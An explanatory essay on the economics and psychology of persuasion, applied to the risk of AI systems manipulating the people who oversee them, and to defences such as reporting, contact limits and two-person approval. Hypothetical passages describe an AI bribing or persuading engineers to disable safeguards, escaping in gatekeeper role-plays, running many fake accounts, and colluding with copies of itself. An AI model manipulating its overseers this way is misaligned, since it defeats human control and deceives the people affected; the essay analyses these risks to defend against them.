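By her own standards, the judge loses nothing by listening. Without an investigation she acquits everyone and is right 70 times out of 100. With the prosecutor's tests she is right about 40 acquittals and 30 convictions, which is also 70. He has kept the whole benefit of the evidence for himself, but he hasn't made her decisions any less accurate. (The 30 innocent people in prison may see it differently.)

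Kamenica and Gentzkow's model assumes an honest prosecutor, which suits some real situations. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant, and drug companies have to register the design of a trial before they know its results. A con artist has no such duty, but being free to lie doesn't raise the limit, because a rational target gives less weight to claims that might be lies. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the persuader does at least as well in their model as in any other form of communication with the same rational target.

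The model excludes payments and threats. An AI system with money could offer the engineer a bribe, and the formula would not predict whether the bribe worked.

### When nobody can check the claims

Suppose now that the prosecutor can say anything he likes and nobody can check it. He will say whatever makes a conviction most likely, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows this, so she learns nothing from him and acquits everyone.

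Economists call costless, unverifiable messages of this kind cheap talk. According to *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024), cheap talk carries no information when the speaker always wants the same decision, as the prosecutor does, or when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides want partly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that a biased adviser can then credibly say roughly, but not exactly, where the truth lies. For example, suppose a roofer knows what share of a roof is damaged, while the owner thinks any share is equally likely. The owner wants to replace only the damaged part, but the roofer wants to replace an extra eighth of the roof. If the owner believed exact figures, the roofer would exaggerate them. Under the usual assumptions, the owner can reliably learn at most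 whether more or less than a quarter of the roof is damaged. If the roofer wanted to replace an extra quarter of the roof, the owner could learn nothing from the roofer's claims.

People who know a persuader is completely selfish can still benefit from listening on some points. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and earns the same whichever one the customer buys. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, so the customer can believe the recommendation. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and both benefit. But the target has to work out which claims a manipulator would gain by lying about.

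*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) found that people trust claims they can't verify more than game theory predicts. In the experiment, a sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and told a receiver which it was, truthfully or not. The receiver earned most by choosing the same number. In one version, the sender earned most if the receiver chose a number 4 higher than the real one. In theory, the receiver in that version should have ignored every message and always chosen 5.

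Receivers took the senders' reports into account, with some reason, because many senders were more honest than they needed to be. When senders reported a 5, the real number averaged 3.25, so receivers who understood this would have chosen about 3. People showed no clear sign of learning to play differently over 31 rounds.

Average earnings were still close to what the theory predicts, so receivers don't seem to have lost much through this trust. They might lose far more against a persuader who lies whenever it is advantageous, because habits that work well with partly honest people would then be a weakness.

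*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tested a wider set of rules, including cheap talk and the prosecutor's kind of persuasion. Participants responded broadly as the theory predicts, though some didn't.

### Mistakes that change the limit

Tadepalli (2022), an economist, asks in *Bayesian Persuasion?* whether the prosecutor model could help people learn from AI systems that might manipulate them. Eric Neyman replies that the model assumes a truthful expert, when the hard part is getting an AI to tell the truth. Charlie Steiner adds that an AI might get the judge to do something other than update rationally. Steiner's problem is more serious for the formula, because the formula's limit applies only to people who reason correctly.

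Reasoning badly doesn't always make someone easier to persuade. De Clippel and Zhang (2020) point out in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that a persuader does worst against someone who never changes their mind and best against someone who believes whatever they hear.

Many people change their minds less than the evidence justifies. Suppose the judge moves only half as far as she should. To bring her from 30% to 50%, the prosecutor needs evidence that would take a rational judge to 70%, so he can win convictions in at most 43% of cases instead of 60%. If she moved less than about 29% of the way, even proof of guilt wouldn't convince her.

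A judge who is slow to update is vulnerable to repetition. Azrieli and Das (2025) show in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that presenting evidence to her in stages can help the prosecutor, whereas a rational judge would reach the same conclusion if she got it all at once. If the slow judge moves only a fifth of the way toward what the evidence warrants each time, one proof of guilt raises her belief that the defendant is guilty from 30% to 44%, and a second raises it to about 55%, so she convicts. She also still thinks the defendant may be guilty after seeing proof of innocence, which gives the prosecutor another chance. His power is still limited in this model, however many rounds he gets.

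Ignoring base rates can be much more dangerous, and De Clippel and Zhang cite evidence that real judges sometimes do this. Suppose the engineer should think that 1% of requests are justified, but instead treats each one as equally likely to be justified or not. If the engineer still needs to be 90% sure to approve a request, a persuader can win approval for all the justified requests and a ninth of the others. That is 12% of all requests, about eleven times the limit for a rational engineer.

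*Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, models a persuader who only wants the target to be wrong, and a target who doesn't realise that their sources are connected. Two possible answers are equally likely, and the target acts only when at least two-thirds sure of one.

Suppose the target hears from ten sources, each right 60% of the time, and doesn't know that one persuader controls them all. A third of the time, the persuader has all ten give the right answer. The rest of the time, four give the right answer and six the wrong one. Each source is still right 60% of the time, so checking any one source's record wouldn't reveal a problem. But a target who treats the sources as independent will side with the majority and be confidently wrong two-thirds of the time.

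With one source, the persuader could do this only a third of the time, and with three, half the time. As the number of sources grows, the success rate approaches 100%. But someone who knew about the arrangement would always get the right answer by trusting the four whenever the sources disagreed.

Levy and colleagues call this a worst case, since the target doesn't suspect that the sources are connected and the persuader may need a great many of them. It still matters for AI, because one system can write hundreds of reviews or run dozens of accounts that seem to belong to different people. The persuader's advantage here comes mainly from controlling the sources, so a moderately intelligent system that controlled all of them could be more dangerous than a brilliant one that spoke only as itself.

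### Explaining facts the target already has

A persuader can mislead people without giving them any new information. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) analyses persuaders who offer an explanation of facts everyone can see. The formula for the judge doesn't cover this because it assumes a perfectly rational person, who would already have considered every possible explanation.

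In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested the idea by showing investors and advisers the same ten-year record of an imaginary company's good and bad years. The company had changed its chief executive once, and the investor had to estimate the chance of a good year under the current one. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate. The investors knew this, but not which kind of adviser they had.

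In one example, the company's real chance of success was 66% until the new chief executive arrived in year 6, and 50% afterwards. An adviser who wanted a high estimate could claim that the change came in year 3 and raised the chance from 33% to 72%. That claim credits the new chief executive with some of the old one's good years, but it looks plausible when compared with the record.

Investors' estimates moved the way their advisers wanted, even when they knew the advisers had no inside information. In one test, investors choosing between the true explanation and one written by an adviser picked the adviser's 49% of the time. Telling investors what their adviser stood to gain didn't bring the average estimate any closer to the truth. Like the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment, this disclosure gave people a reason to be suspicious without showing them what was wrong with the advice.

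The facts limit how far a persuader can mislead people. According to Schwartzstein and Sunderam, explanations that fit the facts better tend to change beliefs less, so an adviser who tells a bolder story makes it less believable. When Barron and Fries made advisers compete with a more convincing explanation, the advisers exaggerated less. A more intelligent persuader could search through far more explanations for one that is both convincing and misleading, but an equally intelligent rival could do the same. In theory, this competition leaves people less misled, though they may also learn less from the facts than they could.

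### Reasons to expect a low ceiling

Superpersuasion, a hypothetical ability to persuade far better than the best humans can, covers very different levels of ability. In text, AI systems already change opinions about policy more than elite debaters do. An AI that could turn almost anyone into a devoted follower would be much more powerful, and one that could make anybody do anything would be more powerful still. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is very probably right, but an AI might only need to persuade someone to do something small, such as clicking "approve".

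One reason to expect a low limit on persuasion is that a conversation conveys little information. People read roughly 240 words a minute, so they can read at most about 3,400 words in a 14-minute chat. AI systems already use much of that capacity. They lost about 30% of their effect when researchers limited them to human speed, and a faster system can't gain that much again because people can't read any faster.

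Still, a few words are enough when they are credible and matter to the person. "Your house is on fire" will get almost anyone to leave work. Credibility seems to limit a persuader more than word count does, and a more intelligent persuader could choose its 3,400 words better.

An AI knows only what the target has typed and whatever else it can find out, and even people who are unusually good at guessing strangers' thoughts miss most of them. This makes it hard to find a sentence that would work on one particular person, but it is less of an obstacle to finding arguments that work on many people.

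The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier give an evolutionary reason to expect a low limit on persuasion. If people had usually lost out by listening to each other, they would have stopped listening, and language would have been useless. In their view, people therefore evolved to be wary. They compare new claims with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and means well, and want better reasons for surprising claims. Mercier argues that propaganda mostly fails when it goes against what people already think.

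This and Levine's finding that people believe most statements by default can both be right if people become careful only when a claim is surprising or accepting it could harm them. The AI experiments fit this explanation fairly well, since Gemini changed many people's views on policy but had less influence over their decisions about money.

However, human wariness developed among people who knew each other and could punish a liar. It may not work as well against a polite stranger who makes plausible claims faster than anyone can check them. Human persuaders may also be well below the limit, although some people argue that evolution must have brought them close to it because persuading others has always been useful. Running has always been useful too, and evolution did not make any runner nearly as fast as a car.

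Finally, a target who feels uneasy can leave or close the laptop. Prisoners rarely talk their way out of prison, even though they have years to try. But leaving protects targets only if they notice the danger in time and can do without the persuader. An engineer whose job is to read an AI system's reports can't stop reading them, and a company that relies on the system may be reluctant to switch it off just because one employee has a bad feeling.

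In informal role-plays, a person playing an AI has sometimes persuaded another person, playing its gatekeeper, to let the AI out. These games are weak evidence because few people took part, most of the conversations are secret, and everyone knew that nothing dangerous would escape.

### Reasons to expect a high one

People who expect AI to become much more persuasive than humans often start by imagining one that can imitate the best human persuaders, then add abilities no human has. It would notice every hesitation, forget nothing and never lose its temper. Before each reply, it could test thousands of alternatives on a simulated version of the target. It is hard to believe that such a system would be no better than the people it imitates.

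It's unclear how much better a more intelligent persuader would do, because some of these abilities have helped less than one might expect. AI agents that knew exactly what the other side wanted in a car sale didn't reliably get better deals, and personalised phishing emails did no better than one well-chosen story. Rehearsing a conversation also requires simulating the other person well, and models have mostly failed to predict a real user's next message.

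Feedback may be a larger advantage. If one script persuades 10% of people and another persuades 11%, it takes about 15,000 conversations with each to tell reliably which is better. The canvassers who competed against AI had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, too few to learn this from experience. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could learn it within an hour and then test something else. Many such small improvements could add up to a skill that no human could acquire.

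This kind of practice works best for outcomes that are common and quick to measure, such as clicks and purchases. An AI can't easily practise persuading engineers to disable safeguards, because it would need to try thousands of engineers and somebody would notice. It would have to rely on what it learned from tasks like selling shoes, which might not work on engineers.

Both sides of the debate use charismatic leaders as evidence. Hitler joined a party with a few dozen members in 1919 and was ruling Germany 14 years later, which suggests to some people that an even better persuader could go further. But many other agitators of the time got nowhere, and the Nazis never won more than about 37% of the vote in a free national election, even during an economic disaster. Rasputin's influence over the last Russian tsar and his wife owed a lot to their belief that he could help their haemophiliac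 son, and he had no such influence over the men who murdered him. It is hard to tell how much of such success was due to skill, because nobody can observe how often the same leader would have succeeded in other countries.

At the extreme, some sequence of words, sounds or images could trigger a chosen action directly. Researchers can make image-recognition programs misidentify objects by changing a picture in ways that people barely notice. Human brains also react to some inputs involuntarily. In 1997, flashing lights in an episode of *Pokémon* sent nearly 700 Japanese viewers to hospital, many with seizures.

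Causing a breakdown such as a seizure, though, is much easier than producing a useful action such as typing in a password. To fool an image-recognition program, researchers usually need a copy of it, a close substitute, or the chance to test it thousands of times. Nobody has a copy of a particular person's brain, and repeated testing changes the person's state, so someone who has heard 50 strange sounds may not respond as they would have at the start.

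A persuader may need to sway only a small share of voters to decide an election. Suppose an AI talks to half of a country's 30 million voters just before an election, and 2% of them switch from one candidate to the other. Those 300,000 people change the margin by 600,000 votes, or 2 percentage points, and many elections are closer than that. The AI can also tell each voter something different. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that a persuader with several targets does better with private, tailored messages, since a public explanation has to convince everyone at once. For example, a candidate could privately promise higher rents to landlords and lower rents to tenants, which could work until the two groups learned of each other's promises.

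This argument requires only a modest advantage, but it also requires access to millions of people who are willing to talk. It assumes that the other candidate doesn't have a similar AI. If both do, much of their influence may cancel out, and the danger would be greatest if one side had far better access than the other.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

A persuader who fails with almost everyone can still succeed by approaching enough people. Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance of agreeing to a dangerous request. The chance that 100 people all refuse is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the persuader has about a 63% chance of getting at least one of them to agree. With 500 people, that chance is over 99%.

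The result depends heavily on what the 1% means. If one person in 100 would always agree and the rest never would, asking 100 different people gives a 63% chance of success, but asking the same person 100 times gives only 1%. If instead the persuader has a single argument with a 1% chance of working on everybody, and otherwise it works on nobody, asking 100 people is no better than asking one.

Failed attempts can also expose the persuader. Suppose that after each refusal there is a 10% chance that the person reports the attempt and someone shuts the AI down. The AI then has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before it is shut down, however many people it could ask. If half of the refusals lead to a shutdown, its chance falls to 2%. Awareness may be more useful here than in a single conversation, because a target who recognises an attempt can protect everyone else by reporting it. An AI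 that approaches thousands of people at once would avoid much of this risk, so limiting how many people it can contact simultaneously also helps.

### Requiring two people to agree

Banks often require two employees to approve a large payment, and a similar rule could apply to dangerous requests from an AI. How much the rule helps depends on who chooses the second person. The table assumes that each person has an independent 1% chance of agreeing.

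| Who has to agree | Chance that the persuader succeeds at least once |
|---|---|
| Any one of 100 people | 63% |
| Any two of 100 people | 26% |
| Both members of a fixed pair, with 100 separate pairs | 1% |

If the AI can look for any two willing people, the rule cuts its chance by little more than half. If the organisation assigns the pairs in advance, the chance falls to 1%, because the two people who agree have to be in the same pair.

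Even fixed pairs are much weaker if their members' decisions are connected. If one member's agreement raises the other's chance of agreeing from 1% to 10%, the persuader's chance of success over 100 pairs rises from 1% to almost 10%. If the other member agrees half the time, it rises to 39%. If the other always follows, it is back to 63% and the rule gives no protection.

Two engineers who both have to approve something may find the same bad argument convincing if they have the same training. The second may sign without reading because the first already has. Or the first, once persuaded, may persuade the second, with the advantage of being a trusted colleague in the same room. The problem could be worse if the two approvers are copies of one AI model, since a message that fools one copy will probably fool the other.

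It can also help to consult two advisers. In a situation Wolitzky describes, a decision-maker does something both advisers would hate whenever their reports disagree. Each adviser then does best by telling the truth if it expects the other to. A homeowner might try this by getting separate quotes from two roofers and hiring neither if the quotes don't match. The plan fails if the roofers talk to each other first, and two AI systems might be able to coordinate without communicating if they came from the same developer and reasoned alike.

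A second approver should therefore see the request before hearing the first one's opinion, and should check the request against a source the AI doesn't control.
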